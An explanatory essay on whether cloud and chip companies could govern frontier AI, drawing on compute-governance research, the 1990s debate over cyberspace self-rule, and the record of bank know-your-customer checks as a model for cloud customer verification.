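# Governing frontier AI through cloud and chip providers

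## What cloud and chip providers control, and what it means for them to govern

Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at any given time, runs on hardware that few companies can supply. Developers train these models on tens of thousands of specialised chips working together in data centres, and they need thousands more to serve the finished models to users. "Compute" means both processing power and the hardware that provides it. Chip providers, above all the American company Nvidia, design and sell the chips. Compute providers buy chips in bulk and rent them out. The largest outside China are the cloud businesses of Amazon, Microsoft and Google.

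Governments already use this hardware to influence AI. They subsidise chip factories, restrict exports of the best chips and set reporting duties for very large training runs. In each case, the state makes the rules and companies obey them. But a company that can withhold chips from an AI developer has more direct control over that developer than most regulators do, and it could use that control to enforce a state's rules or its own. How far such companies could replace territorial states in making and enforcing rules for AI depends first on what they physically control.

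### One training run, from chip design to finished model

Suppose a developer wants 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips for ninety days. Amazon Web Services announced a cluster of that size in 2023. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) puts its power draw at more than 25 megawatts, excluding networking, storage and cooling. Training clusters can now need hundreds of megawatts, according to *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (Cruzes, 2026), a survey of the physical side of AI.

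Nvidia designs its chips but does not manufacture them. It knows its direct buyers and can refuse or ration their orders. It generally doesn't know who later rents time on the chips, and it mostly loses control of them once they are sold, unless a contract or a mechanism in the chip preserves that control.

The factory almost certainly belongs to TSMC, a Taiwanese company that depends on lithography machines made only by the Dutch firm ASML. TSMC knows whose chips it is making and how many. A refusal from TSMC would be devastating but slow, since it would stop next year's chips and leave every existing one running. Server makers then mount the chips in machines, typically eight to each, so the developer's order comes to 2,500 machines. A server maker knows who bought the machines and where it shipped them, and it can turn down an order. Like TSMC, it has no power over machines already in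 use.

The data-centre operator comes next. It supplies the building, electricity, cooling and network lines, and is often the cloud provider itself but sometimes a landlord. A landlord can monitor electricity use and cut the power, though cutting it would affect every customer in the hall.

The cloud provider has the most precise control, because it can close one customer's account without affecting the others. It also knows a fair amount about what that customer is doing. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) argues that providers hold at least billing records and basic technical data on how customers use the hardware, and could probably use these to work out whether a customer is training a frontier model and how much compute the job has used. Internet traffic is one clue, because a cluster that serves users needs it constantly, whereas a cluster in training mostly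 reads data stored on site (Heim, Anderljung and Belfield, 2024, *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute*). These are arguments by supporters of the approach about what should be feasible, and *Governing Through the Cloud* itself lists resistance to evasion among the unsolved problems.

A provider cannot tell what kind of data went into a model, or whether the developer ran a particular safety test, without direct access to the customer's code and data. So it could plausibly police a rule that developers must report any training run above a certain size, but it cannot yet police a rule that they must test whether a model could help with biological weapons before releasing it. Heim, Fist and their co-authors hope that "confidential computing" will eventually let customers prove what kind of data they used or which tests they ran without exposing their data, but that needs more research.

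The AI developer, at the end of the chain, can see everything about the training run and stop it at will. It also ends up with the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the finished system, which no supplier can take back. A copy of the weights can run on someone else's machines, using far less hardware than training took. The cloud provider therefore has the most control while a model is being trained or is serving large numbers of people, and little control over copies in small-scale use.

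Some developers, including Google and Meta, own their data centres instead of renting computing power, and other leading developers have close partnerships with a large cloud company. *Governing Through the Cloud* proposes extending any duties to in-house computing, so that developers can't avoid them by using their own data centres. This would formally close the loophole, but companies that own their data centres would be monitoring themselves.

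### Why compute looks governable

The standard case for governing AI through its hardware comes from a 2024 paper by Sastry and colleagues, nineteen authors from OpenAI, universities and research institutes. They credit Tim Hwang with raising the subject in 2018. They compare compute with the other ingredients of AI (data, algorithms and skilled people) and find that only compute rates highly on four counts.

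A large AI data centre would be hard to build discreetly because it can cover several football fields, cost billions of dollars and require permits and a major grid connection. However, an operator could put one underground or inside another industrial site, and finding the building does not show what its computers are doing.

Compute is excludable: whoever holds the chips can keep others from using them. Once a researcher has published an algorithm, anybody can copy it at no cost, and the US government could not contain even the RSA encryption method in the 1970s. A chip can do only so much work per second, so capacity taken by one user is unavailable to others.

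Compute is also quantifiable, since chips can be counted and have published speeds. Its supply chain is concentrated, with only a handful of companies at each step and just one at some.

Excludability matters most to the question of companies as rule-makers. The paper traces it to possession, since whoever has the chip controls its network connection and power supply. No statute confers this control. A state that wants to use it has to command or persuade the company, or seize the building that houses the chips.

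These controls are useful only as long as AI capability depends on compute. It has for more than a decade, and the compute used to train notable models doubled about every six months from 2010, growing some 350 million times over thirteen years. But researchers also keep finding ways to get the same capability from less compute, and some dangerous capabilities may never need much. Heim, Anderljung and Belfield give the example of AlphaFold 2, which surpassed humans at predicting protein structures using fewer than 10²³ operations, about a hundredth of what models like GPT-4 took. They argue that the most capable models of any given year will still come from the few developers with the most compute. That argument seems right if the concern is the leading developers, but it helps much less if models become dangerous at a fixed level of capability, because each year more developers can reach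 that level with hardware nobody is monitoring.

### How to measure a training run

The unit of account is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, in Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, give two ways of estimating the total for a training run. One counts operations from the model's design and the amount of training data, which only the developer normally knows. The other works from the hardware:

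training FLOP = number of chips × peak speed of each chip × share of peak achieved × seconds

Chips achieve only a share of their peak performance because they spend much of their time waiting for memory and for each other. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimates this share at around 30 to 50 per cent for large runs.

An H100 has a peak speed of roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP per second at the 16-bit precision common in training. At 40 per cent of that speed, the 20,000 chips in the example would perform about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds). The cloud provider knows the number of chips, their type and the rental period, so only the percentage of peak speed is uncertain. It can still calculate an upper limit without looking at any code, by assuming the chips ran at full speed throughout, which gives about 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

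That uncertainty matters when a training run is close to a compute threshold, the amount of compute above which a legal duty applies. Under the European Union's AI Act, regulators presume that a model trained on more than 10²⁵ FLOP has "high-impact capabilities" and so poses systemic risk, though the developer may contest this with evidence about what the model can do (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*). In the United States, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required developers to notify the government of training runs above 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. The example run would exceed only the European threshold, but another eight weeks on the same chips would also put it over the American threshold of 10²⁶.

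The order separately required reporting of any cluster in one data centre that had fast links between its machines and could perform 10²⁰ operations per second. The 20,000 chips reach a fifth of that speed, so a developer could have used them to train a reportable model in about five months without having to report the cluster.

A fixed compute threshold covers more models over time. No publicly known model had reached 10²⁶ when the order came out. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and xAI's Grok-3, the first model that Epoch AI estimates to have passed the threshold, came out the following month. Extrapolating the trend, Epoch AI expected around 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. The European Commission also uses a lower threshold, 10²³ FLOP, as one sign that a model is general-purpose, but it concedes that training compute is an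 "imperfect proxy" for generality and capability, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study by Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, discusses the difficulty of estimating compute for complex model designs and the need for standard methods.

Export controls need a different measure because officials deciding on a shipment know a chip's capabilities but not how it will be used. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that runs the controls, uses total processing performance (TPP), which is the chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length, in bits, of the numbers it operates on. Multiplying by length keeps a chip from appearing twice as powerful just because it handles numbers half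 as long. An H100 has a TPP of about 16,000. Aggregate TPP is the sum over a group of chips, about 320 million for the cluster in the example.

### Agent, partner or rule-maker

The reason a cloud company refuses to serve an AI developer matters a great deal politically, even though the developer's experience is much the same in each case. A refusal might come from one of broadly three arrangements.

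The company may be acting as the state's agent. Accounts of regulation usually have two parties, a regulator and a target. *Theorizing Regulatory Intermediaries* (Abbott, Levi-Faur and Snidal, 2017) adds an intermediary, which is any actor that works with the regulator to affect the target's behaviour. Airlines already play this part when they check passengers' identities and deny boarding on a government's instructions. For AI, the state would be the regulator, the AI developer the target and the cloud provider the intermediary.

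Regulators use intermediaries to supply what they lack, and Abbott, Levi-Faur and Snidal name four such assets: operational capacity, expertise, independence and legitimacy. Cloud providers have plenty of the first two. They are weaker on independence, because the developer they would be policing is also a paying customer and sometimes a business partner. Abbott, Levi-Faur and Snidal warn about this pattern, in which a regulated party pays its own monitor and can shop around for a lenient one. They cite the credit rating agencies, whose judgments regulators wrote into bank capital rules. Many critics think the agencies favoured private interests and failed badly in the financial crisis.

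The same paper describes how intermediaries also influence regulation. An intermediary often understands the regulated business better than the regulator does, and where a rule is vague, it has to decide what the rule means in practice. This can gradually become a different arrangement in which the company and the state make the rule together, for instance when officials set an aim and the company writes the details, or when the two negotiate terms. *Two Logics of Indirect Governance* (Abbott, Genschel and colleagues, 2015) makes a related distinction between delegation and orchestration, in which the intermediary joins voluntarily to pursue a common goal. Because the intermediary is then free to leave, it has a say in the terms.

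Or the company may be a private rule-maker, setting and enforcing rules for others on its own authority. It can do this through contracts, through code or by refusing to do business. A cloud provider's terms of service are a typical example.

Real cases mix these arrangements, and companies have reasons to describe their own as one kind when it is closer to another. Two questions that help to place a case are who writes the rule and how it is enforced, which may be through a fine, a prison sentence, a breach-of-contract claim or a disconnected server. Cruzes distinguishes legal sovereignty, which concerns jurisdiction and formal ownership, from operational sovereignty, the practical ability to observe a system and act on it. States generally have more legal sovereignty, and cloud companies have more operational sovereignty.

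It also matters who can contest a decision. The AI Act gives developers a procedure for disputing their classification. Heim, Anderljung and Belfield want any government controls on compute to come with judicial review, public consultation and whistleblower protection. A company enforcing its own contract does not have to offer its customers any of these unless the contract or a law requires it.

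Whether a developer can escape a rule by changing provider depends on who made the rule. If every provider is applying the same state's rule, changing provider achieves nothing, and the developer would have to find another jurisdiction. If the rule is a provider's own, the developer can move to a rival with spare chips and different terms. How quickly it could move depends partly on engineering. Cruzes rates the portability of training as low, because thousands of tightly synchronised chips need power, cooling and networking that few sites can offer, and the portability of serving a finished model as medium. These are qualitative judgments about moving the work itself, and a developer choosing a provider for its next model has more freedom than one halfway through a ninety-day training run.

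## The 1996 argument that networks, not states, should make the rules of the internet

In the mid-1990s, before cloud computing, a few American legal scholars based a theory of government on the idea that people can escape a private rule by changing provider. They were thinking of services such as CompuServe and America Online, which sold subscribers access to e-mail, chat rooms and discussion groups. They argued that the people who ran such networks, together with their users, had a better claim to make the rules of the internet than any territorial state. Cloud companies also run machines that other people use remotely, so it matters here how much of the argument survived.

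### Four links between territory and law

*Law And Borders* (Johnson and Post, 1996) begins with four reasons why law normally stops at a border. The first is power, since a state enforces its law by controlling people and property. The United States does not apply its trademark law to a Brazilian business in Brazil partly because it would have to coerce people whom only Brazil may coerce. The second is effects. A sign over Jones' Restaurant in Rio de Janeiro does not harm a Jones' Restaurant in Oslo, because the two have no customers in common. The third is legitimacy, since the law binds the people who live inside the border and so needs their consent. The fourth is notice, since travellers who cross a border know that the rules may have changed.

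Johnson and Post thought the internet broke all four links between territory and law. Too many messages crossed borders for any government to inspect, and US customs officials had already given up on material sent by modem, claiming authority only over physical goods. A web page on a server in Brazil had no more effect on Brazilians than one on a server in Belgium. No local population had a better claim than any other to regulate the internet. Users usually had no idea where a server was, so they could not know whose law applied.

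They also warned against letting a state regulate every page its residents could open. Minnesota's attorney general had claimed authority over a foreign gambling page on that basis. By the same reasoning, Singapore and Iraq could regulate American companies' pages, and every page would be subject to every country's laws at once.

On this view, a state might regain its power over the internet and still have no right to use it, because effects, legitimacy and notice have more to do with what a state may fairly do than with what it can do.

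### Operators, users and deferential states

Johnson and Post proposed replacing the old border with a new one made of screens and passwords. They wrote that nobody strays online by accident, and that a person who logs in to America Online knows its terms of service apply there. They therefore argued that courts should treat cyberspace as a separate place with its own law, and ask which rules suited the people taking part in an online transaction rather than where it "really" happened.

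System operators and users would write those rules. Operators could already banish anyone by cancelling a password, and users had weaker sanctions such as shunning. Johnson and Post compared the result to the law merchant, the commercial law that medieval traders developed for themselves because local lords understood little beyond land claims. Each service or discussion group could have its own rules, and Johnson and Post did not expect one uniform law of the internet.

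LambdaMOO, a small virtual world that Jennifer Mnookin describes in a chapter of Ludlow's collection *Crypto Anarchy, Cyberstates, and Pirate Utopias*, gives an idea of how this worked in practice. Pavel Curtis, a researcher at Xerox, created it in 1990 and governed it with a few other "wizards" as benevolent dictators. By early 1993 more than 800 people a week were connecting and the wizards could no longer keep the peace, so Curtis handed social rule-making to the users. Any user who met minimal criteria could start a petition. Once it had ten signatures, a wizard checked that it was, among other things, technically feasible and unlikely to conflict with real-world law. Curtis acknowledged that he could still shut the whole place down, and promised not to. The users had a legislature, but it ran on a machine that someone else controlled, and the wizards had already accepted that the state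 had final authority.

Johnson and Post argued that states should accept online rules in the spirit of two familiar models, comity and delegation. Under comity, a court gives effect to another country's laws and judgments out of respect and convenience, while taking account of the rights of its own citizens. Under delegation, a government leaves rule-making to a body that knows the activity better, as it does with churches, clubs and stock exchanges.

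Johnson and Post argued that states should defer to an online community's rules only if those rules do not "fundamentally impinge upon the vital interests of others who never visit this new space". They illustrated this condition more than they defined it. For instance, they thought an online authority should leave the US military in control of its ".mil" addresses and respect the government's interest in preventing counterfeiting. But they denied that Minnesota could forbid a Ponzi scheme on a Cayman Islands web page that took money from Minnesotans, even though most of the victims would presumably have considered their interests vital.

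### Exit as a form of consent

Post had explained the mechanics in *Anarchy, State, and the Internet* (1995), an essay that Ludlow reprints. He used the legal scholar Robert Ellickson's list of five sources of control over behaviour: a person's own ethics, contracts with other people, social norms, the rules of organisations, and government. Post asked which would prevail when they conflicted online.

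Post thought the organisations that ran networks had an advantage over states in making rules, because a computer network consists of rules. Its protocols specify which messages may enter and where they go, and the software rejects everything else, so a user is either on a network such as America Online or not. Post admitted that software could not recognise fraud, but it could exclude anonymous or encrypted messages. An operator whose machines handled all the traffic could also read it. Prodigy, another online service, reportedly scanned e-mail for seven swear words.

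Governments could still coerce network operators, who had no such power over governments, and Post expected states to exploit this. Because users were numerous and hard to find, a state would put pressure on the network administrators who controlled their access. Post was optimistic because of exit, the ability of people under a rule to get away from it. For example, the US government might force his employer, Georgetown University, to ban pornographic images from its network, but users would then find the images on another network in a country that allowed them. A state could easily control each network but not the range of rules available across all of them, and people would choose among those rules in what Post called a market for rules.

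The moral argument also depended on people's ability to leave. Political philosophers have often said that citizens consent to their government by staying in the country. Johnson and Post considered this largely a fiction, because emigrating is so hard. Online, people could switch from one set of rules to another several times a day, so staying was a meaningful sign of consent. They compared this with the economist Charles Tiebout's model of towns competing for residents, which gives good results under four assumptions: there are always more towns to choose from, moving is free, everyone knows what each town offers, and no town's policies affect its neighbours. They suggested that cyberspace came closer to meeting these assumptions than the physical world did.

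Post knew that the last assumption was the weak one. He compared a network whose rules harm people on other networks to a town that pollutes its neighbour's water. Every network might gain from an agreement to stop, but each would have a reason to cheat. He thought this might be the most important problem for anyone interested in the future of cyberspace.

Joel Reidenberg, a law professor at Fordham University, took a more moderate position in his 1996 article *Governing Networks and Rule-Making in Cyberspace*. He agreed that territorial borders were becoming less important and that networks had some attributes of governments, including members, rules and means of enforcement. But he described networks as semi-sovereign, with states keeping a role and influencing them largely through incentives. His position is closer to the shared rule-making in Abbott and colleagues' account of intermediaries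 than to full self-government.

Johnson and Post later restated their case as a problem of design in *The New 'Civic Virtue' of the Internet*. They required a good system of government to give a voice in each rule both to the people it controls and to the people who feel its effects. Territorial states can meet both requirements when a rule's effects stay local. But suppose somebody in France puts American authors' work on a web page in a way that French copyright law allows and American law forbids. If French law applies, the authors have had no say in a rule that costs them money, and if American law applies, it binds a French publisher who had no say in it.

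Their solution was to let competing sets of rules "pull and tug" against each other while people moved between them. They explored this with a computer model, based on work by the biologist Stuart Kauffman, whose elements can be thought of as light bulbs that are on or off. How well each element does depends on its own state and the states of certain others. They wanted groups to be free to make decisions that had some effect on outsiders, who would respond with strategies of their own. This allowed more spillover than the condition in *Law And Borders* did, and it relied on outsiders having some effective way to respond.

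### Goldsmith and the other critics

Jack Goldsmith, then a law professor at Chicago, wrote the best-known reply, *Against Cyberanarchy* (1998). He pointed out that people online are also in physical places, and sometimes hurt people in other places. Countries had dealt with such cases for decades. The US Supreme Court had applied American competition law to London reinsurers for conduct legal in England, because that conduct had substantial effects in the United States. Goldsmith argued that overlapping laws were a normal burden of international business, and that Johnson and Post were judging the internet by a strict idea of territory that lawyers had abandoned in the middle of the twentieth century.

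In *Regulation of the Internet* (1998), Goldsmith accused Johnson and Post of treating cyberspace as if it were sealed off from the real world. His most useful distinction is between default and mandatory laws. A default law applies unless the parties agree otherwise. Dell's website could tell buyers worldwide that Texas law governed their claims, and online communities could make similar arrangements. Mandatory laws apply whatever the parties want, usually to protect people from their own choices or to protect third parties. For example, companies that fix prices by e-mail may accept the network's rules, but their customers have not agreed to them.

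Goldsmith also had an answer to the Minnesota problem. A country may claim authority over the whole internet, but it can generally enforce its laws only against people who are present or have assets there, people it can extradite, or people against whom a foreign court will enforce its judgments. Most web publishers therefore had little to fear from most governments. A state that couldn't reach a foreign publisher could still act against local users, local internet providers, and hardware and software inside its territory. Some people would get around these measures, but Goldsmith argued that regulation can be effective without being perfect, provided it makes the activity sufficiently harder or more expensive.

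In December 1995 Bavarian officials threatened to prosecute CompuServe for carrying discussion groups that broke German pornography law. CompuServe had an office, staff and servers in Germany, so it complied. It could not yet block only German subscribers, so customers all over the world lost access to the groups. The case showed that a territorial state could regulate the internet, and that its law could restrict users in other countries too.

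Other critics worried more about private power. Neil Netanel argued in 2000, from liberal democratic theory, that self-governing online communities would let majorities mistreat minorities and would lead to discrimination, invasions of privacy and unequal access. Leaving was a poor remedy for someone whose friends or livelihood were in the community mistreating them. Netanel wanted democratic states to keep the power to intervene. Post (2002) notes in *Against "Against Cyberanarchy"* that Netanel also rejected the claim that international law stops states from regulating conduct abroad.

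Lawrence Lessig accepted that network design governs behaviour but drew a different lesson. In *Code and Other Laws of Cyberspace* (1999), he treated software architecture as a regulator alongside law, social norms and markets. He argued that the internet of the mid-1990s was hard to regulate because engineers had built it that way, and that companies and governments could rebuild it to identify users and track what they did. If code regulates people as law does, citizens have reason to care who writes it and what values it contains. Post reviewed the book in *What Larry Doesn't Get* (2000). In his earlier essay with Johnson on civic virtue, he had clearly preferred many rival codes, and freedom to move between them, to a collective decision about which was best.

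Post answered Goldsmith in 2002. He imagined two law professors on a New York street corner in 1900, one amazed by the telegraph and the other insisting that it was no different from the mail and that settled law was enough to govern it. The second professor would have been defending the territorial rules that Goldsmith called obsolete. Post argued that settled principles had changed before when the world changed, so their being settled was little proof that they would still be enough.

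His second point was that a legal rule that works for one cross-border sale may fail for a billion. In 1995 a critic of Scientology posted copyrighted church texts to a discussion group, and the church sued Netcom, the internet provider whose servers had automatically copied them. Under existing law Netcom had probably infringed copyright, and so had the operator of every other server in the world that carried the texts. Judge Ronald Whyte decided that this made no sense and held that Netcom was not directly liable.

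Post then asked readers to imagine a map with a point of light for every event in the world that affects Singapore. In 1450, nearly all the points would be in or near Singapore. In 1950, more would be far away, but the bright patch would still show the country's borders. A map of online events would have almost no pattern. A rule that lets a country regulate whatever affects it would therefore let every country regulate nearly everything.

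I don't want to understate this.

The point about scale seriously weakens Goldsmith's claim that online transactions are functionally identical to those by post or telephone, but it gives less support to the idea that someone other than a state should make the rules. Judge Whyte, a US federal judge interpreting a US statute, dealt with scale by changing how that statute applied.

### Yahoo in Paris, and a court for domain names

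In 2000 a French anti-racism league and a Jewish students' union sued Yahoo in Paris because French users could find Nazi memorabilia on its American auction site that French law forbids sellers to display. Yahoo said that its servers were in the United States and that it could not pick out French visitors. The court's experts estimated that Yahoo could identify about 70 per cent of them from their internet addresses, and perhaps 90 per cent if it also asked visitors for their nationality. In November the judge gave Yahoo three months to block French access, after which it would have to pay 100,000 francs a day. Yahoo banned such items from its auctions early in 2001, but denied that the judgment was the reason.

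A US district court then declared the order unenforceable in the United States on free-speech grounds, but an appeals court dismissed Yahoo's case in 2006 without settling that question. In *Who Controls the Internet?*, published the same year, Goldsmith and Tim Wu used the dispute to argue more broadly that states govern the internet by putting pressure on intermediaries with a local presence, such as internet providers, search engines and payment companies. Post had predicted this method in 1995, but he expected exit to defeat it more often than it did. Exit may have defeated it less often because large companies want to keep doing business in large countries. Post's worry about spillovers proved more accurate, since Americans also lost access to the auctions.

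The 1996 argument held up better for domain names. Johnson and Post had used them as their main example, proposing a global, internet-based authority to settle conflicts between names and trademarks. In 1999 ICANN, the Californian non-profit corporation that coordinates domain names, adopted something quite similar. Anyone who registers a ".com" name agrees by contract to ICANN's dispute policy. A trademark owner can then take the name by showing that it is identical or confusingly similar to the trademark, that the holder has no legitimate interest in it, and that the holder registered and used it in bad faith. A private panel decides, and the registrar transfers or cancels the name without help from police or bailiffs.

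The World Intellectual Property Organization, a United Nations agency that runs some of these panels, counted one case in 1999, 1,857 in 2000 and about 6,200 in 2023, including some under national versions of the policy. The system works without being tied to a territory, but a ".com" holder who dislikes the policy cannot switch to a registrar with a different one, because every ".com" registrar has to impose it. States also play a part. ICANN worked under an agreement with the US Commerce Department until 2016, and a losing holder can stop a transfer by suing in a national court within ten business days.

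The policy is also open to outsiders, since a trademark owner can complain without ever having registered a domain name. But it treats the two sides unevenly, because the complainant chooses which organisation hears the case, and this gives those organisations a reason to please complainants.

### What carries over to AI compute

The claim that states have lost their power is weak when applied to AI chips. A training cluster sits in a building with an owner, which is the kind of local asset Goldsmith said a state needs to enforce its laws. Post's networks could escape a hostile government by copying their files to another country, but a data-centre operator would have to move thousands of servers and find another grid connection. Chips are also physical goods, which customs officials in 1996 still expected to control.

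Scale also helps the state regulate training, since the largest runs are still few enough for officials to examine one by one. Post's argument applies better to finished models, which may answer questions from people in almost every country at once.

The effects of frontier AI are scattered across countries, like the lights on Post's map. A model trained in Texas could help someone in one country defraud people in another, and neither population votes in Texas. So the state that hosts a data centre cannot claim to represent everyone at risk. The cloud company has an even weaker claim, because its authority comes from a contract with the developer that the people at risk never signed.

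Johnson and Post's condition that a network's rules not threaten the vital interests of outsiders is hard to meet here. A discussion group's rules seldom threaten people who never visit it, but the main purpose of rules about models that might help make biological weapons is to protect such people. If a cloud company's terms are too lax, the condition gives states no reason to defer to them. States have more reason to defer when a company adds stricter terms of its own, although those could also hurt outsiders, for instance if a refusal of service shut down a system that a hospital relied on. The argument therefore supports cloud companies as an additional source of rules much better than as a replacement for states. A provider and a developer can settle matters such as price, reliability and confidentiality between themselves, and these are largely covered by the default rules that Goldsmith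 was happy to leave to private parties.

The argument from consent is in one way more convincing for AI compute than it was for online services in 1996. An AI developer renting thousands of chips has lawyers and may be able to negotiate, whereas America Online's subscribers mostly accepted the terms they were given. But the developer has fewer alternatives. Johnson and Post noted that starting a new discussion group took a few lines of code, and they dismissed claims to a right of access to online services for as long as anyone could create a new one instantly. They treated claims to use "physical pipelines" such as telephone lines differently. AI compute looks much more like a pipeline, and concentration in the chip and cloud markets makes it even harder to switch providers.

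Remote rental restores some of the original argument's force. A developer in one country can rent chips in a second country from a company based in a third, and all three countries could claim the right to regulate the same training run. No goods cross a border when the developer logs in, so customs officers have nothing to inspect, and the provider may not know who or where the real customer is, especially if a reseller stands between them. The November 2026 US rule on renting AI chips abroad responds to this gap.

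The remote customer still needs a machine in some country, and that country's government can require the machine's operator to identify its users. A developer who wants to avoid this needs a country that has enough chips and doesn't impose that requirement. Few countries meet both conditions for a frontier training run, but many more do for running a copy of a finished model on a small scale.

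## Customer checks by banks, and the US attempt to require them of cloud providers

A government that wants cloud providers to identify their users can borrow a model from banking. For decades, states have required banks to identify their customers, monitor their transactions and report anything suspicious. These duties, called know-your-customer (KYC) checks, have made banks probably the most developed example of regulatory intermediaries. The United States began trying to extend them to cloud providers in 2021.

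### How a bank checks a customer

Suppose a company that says it imports furniture applies for an account at an American bank. The bank asks for registration documents and confirms that the company exists. It also has to identify the beneficial owners, the people behind the company, since the registered owner may be another company. The usual American test covers anyone who owns at least 25 per cent of the company or has substantial control over it. If five partners each owned a fifth, none would meet the ownership threshold, and the bank would have to rely on the vaguer test of control.

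The bank then rates the risk. A customer with foreign owners and large overseas payments gets "enhanced due diligence", which means more questions about the source of the money and closer monitoring afterwards. Software compares the payments with what the customer said about its business. If the furniture importer starts receiving round sums from a dozen unrelated people and sending them abroad the same day, an employee looks into it and may file a suspicious activity report with the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a unit of the US Treasury. The bank must not tell the customer about the report. It can refuse or close an account if it isn't satisfied, and it has to freeze the money of anyone on a sanctions list.

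In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) trace these duties to the Bank Secrecy Act and its later amendments. They also describe the Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 countries set up in 1989 and whose forty recommendations give member states a common template for their own laws. The task force publishes a list of countries with poor safeguards, and customers from those countries then face extra checks everywhere else. A separate network lets 166 national financial intelligence units exchange what they learn.

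American regulators did not enforce the reporting rules from 1972 to 1985, and many banks ignored them. Then the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty, and reporting rose sharply across the industry. Evasion also rose, because banks had to report cash transactions above $10,000 in a day and customers split their deposits to stay below that limit. This practice, known as structuring, continued until Congress made it a crime in itself.

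### How much criminal money the checks catch

In *Anti-money laundering* (2020), a well-known attack on the whole system, Ronald Pol estimated that it affects less than 0.1 per cent of criminal finances and that compliance costs more than a hundred times what the authorities recover. *The Anti-Money Laundering Fraud* (2021), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, quotes the sums behind these estimates. Authorities intercept about $3 billion of some $3 trillion in criminal money a year, while banks and other businesses spend over $300 billion on compliance and pay another $8 billion in penalties.

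Official estimates are higher but still very small. The New Zealand news site interest.co.nz reports a United Nations estimate of 0.2 per cent worldwide, from 2011, and an estimate of 1.1 per cent for Europe, from the EU's police agency, Europol, in 2016. In a 2023 report on financial crime, Europol still put the share below 2 per cent. These figures cover different places and rest on guesses about criminal income, which nobody can count directly, and Pol concedes in his abstract that the data are "poorly validated". I would not put weight on the difference between 0.1 and 1 per cent, but on any of these estimates criminals keep at least 98 per cent of the money.

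The cost figures are also uncertain. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that financial crime compliance cost $40.7 billion in the United States in 2022, and $274.1 billion worldwide. The estimate comes from LexisNexis Risk Solutions, which sells compliance services, and banks would presumably do some of this checking anyway to protect themselves from fraud. It does seem clear that financial companies bear most of the cost. The 2024 federal budget set aside $229 million for FinCEN, which oversees these duties, while American financial companies were spending well over a hundred times as much on carrying them out.

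Defenders of the checks can reply that intercepted money is the wrong thing to count. If a drug dealer keeps his cash in a garage because no bank will take it, the checks have made his life harder without intercepting anything. Pol himself, in the earlier article *Uncomfortable truths?*, treated the interception rate only as an "interim proxy" for effectiveness. Ferwerda (2018) spoke to policy makers, practitioners and prosecutors around the European Union, who gave aims for the policy ranging from confiscating assets to fighting tax evasion. Some simply wanted to comply with the forty recommendations.

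Defenders of customer checks by banks also argue that the checks provide intelligence. American banks and other financial companies file more than four million suspicious activity reports a year, and investigators search them for people they already suspect. A report can help convict a trafficker even if investigators recover no money.

I think this reply is a fair criticism of Pol's arithmetic but weak evidence that the system is worth its cost. Deterrence is hard to observe, and a report in a convicted criminal's file may have contributed nothing to the conviction. The evasion that followed the Bank of Boston penalty shows that the checks changed behaviour, but not how many criminals gave up and how many found another route.

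The Florence School of Banking and Finance argues that, without reliable figures on money laundering, regulators end up focusing on penalising companies for non-compliance. A bank can then avoid penalties by keeping its paperwork in order, whether or not it stops any criminals.

Fear of penalties also leads banks to drop whole classes of customer instead of judging them one by one, which bankers call de-risking. In 2013 Barclays decided to close the accounts of many small money-transfer firms. One of them, Dahabshiil, carried much of the money that Somalis abroad sent home, and had to go to the High Court in London to keep its account a few months longer. But the US Treasury's 2023 strategy on de-risking found that profit was the main factor. Small customers who need expensive checks often bring in too little money to be worth keeping.

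No law required Barclays to stop serving Somali families. But regulators fine banks that fail to stop money launderers and rarely penalise them for turning away honest customers, so a cautious bank will in effect apply a stricter rule than the state's and refuse people it could legally serve. Those people usually have nowhere to appeal.

### From foreign hackers to large AI models

President Trump signed the first American order on cloud customers, Executive Order 13984, on 19 January 2021, the day before he left office. It was a response to foreign hackers, who were renting American servers for attacks and then switching to others before investigators could obtain any records. Some rented through foreign resellers that might keep no records. The order required the Commerce Department to propose rules that would make American providers verify the identity of foreign customers. Its legal basis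 was the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the statute presidents use for most sanctions.

Egan and Heim's proposal of October 2023 addressed a different problem. US export controls stopped Chinese companies from buying the best AI chips, but nothing stopped them from renting those chips by the hour. Egan and Heim opposed a complete ban on such rentals. They argued that cloud access gives the government finer control than an export licence does, because a provider can meter a rented chip and switch it off, while a chip shipped abroad cannot be taken back. They also argued that a ban would push Chinese developers towards their own hardware or other countries' clouds, where American officials would see less.

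The proposed scheme would require detailed checks on very few customers. It would apply above a compute threshold, initially set at about the amount used to train GPT-4 or Claude 2, which only a handful of models had reached. GPT-4 had cost an estimated $50 million to train, so any company affected could afford to comply. Providers would collect much of the same information about these customers as banks do, including the names of directors and the birth dates and nationalities of beneficial owners. They would also ask what the compute was for and whether the customer was subletting it.

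The provider would then compare the customer with a "high-risk" profile written by the government and report any match. Possible signs of high risk included unclear funding, senior managers with current posts at research institutions in a country of concern, and a request for far more compute than the leading models at the time had needed. Since a customer's total use only becomes clear as it builds up, Egan and Heim suggested warnings at, say, 50 and 80 per cent of the threshold. A customer who reached the threshold without passing the checks would lose access. Egan and Heim expected few borderline cases, because most customers use either vastly less compute than frontier developers or about as much.

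They drew several lessons from banking. Regulators should be willing to impose serious fines from the start, and should consider paying whistleblowers. Providers would have to watch for customers who split one large project among several accounts or companies. To detect this, competing providers would need to compare their customers, which antitrust law might forbid. One possible solution is private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two companies identify the customers they share without revealing the rest.

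Egan and Heim also hoped that a new federal register of beneficial owners, due to open in January 2024, would make shell companies less useful. But in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States from reporting to the register.

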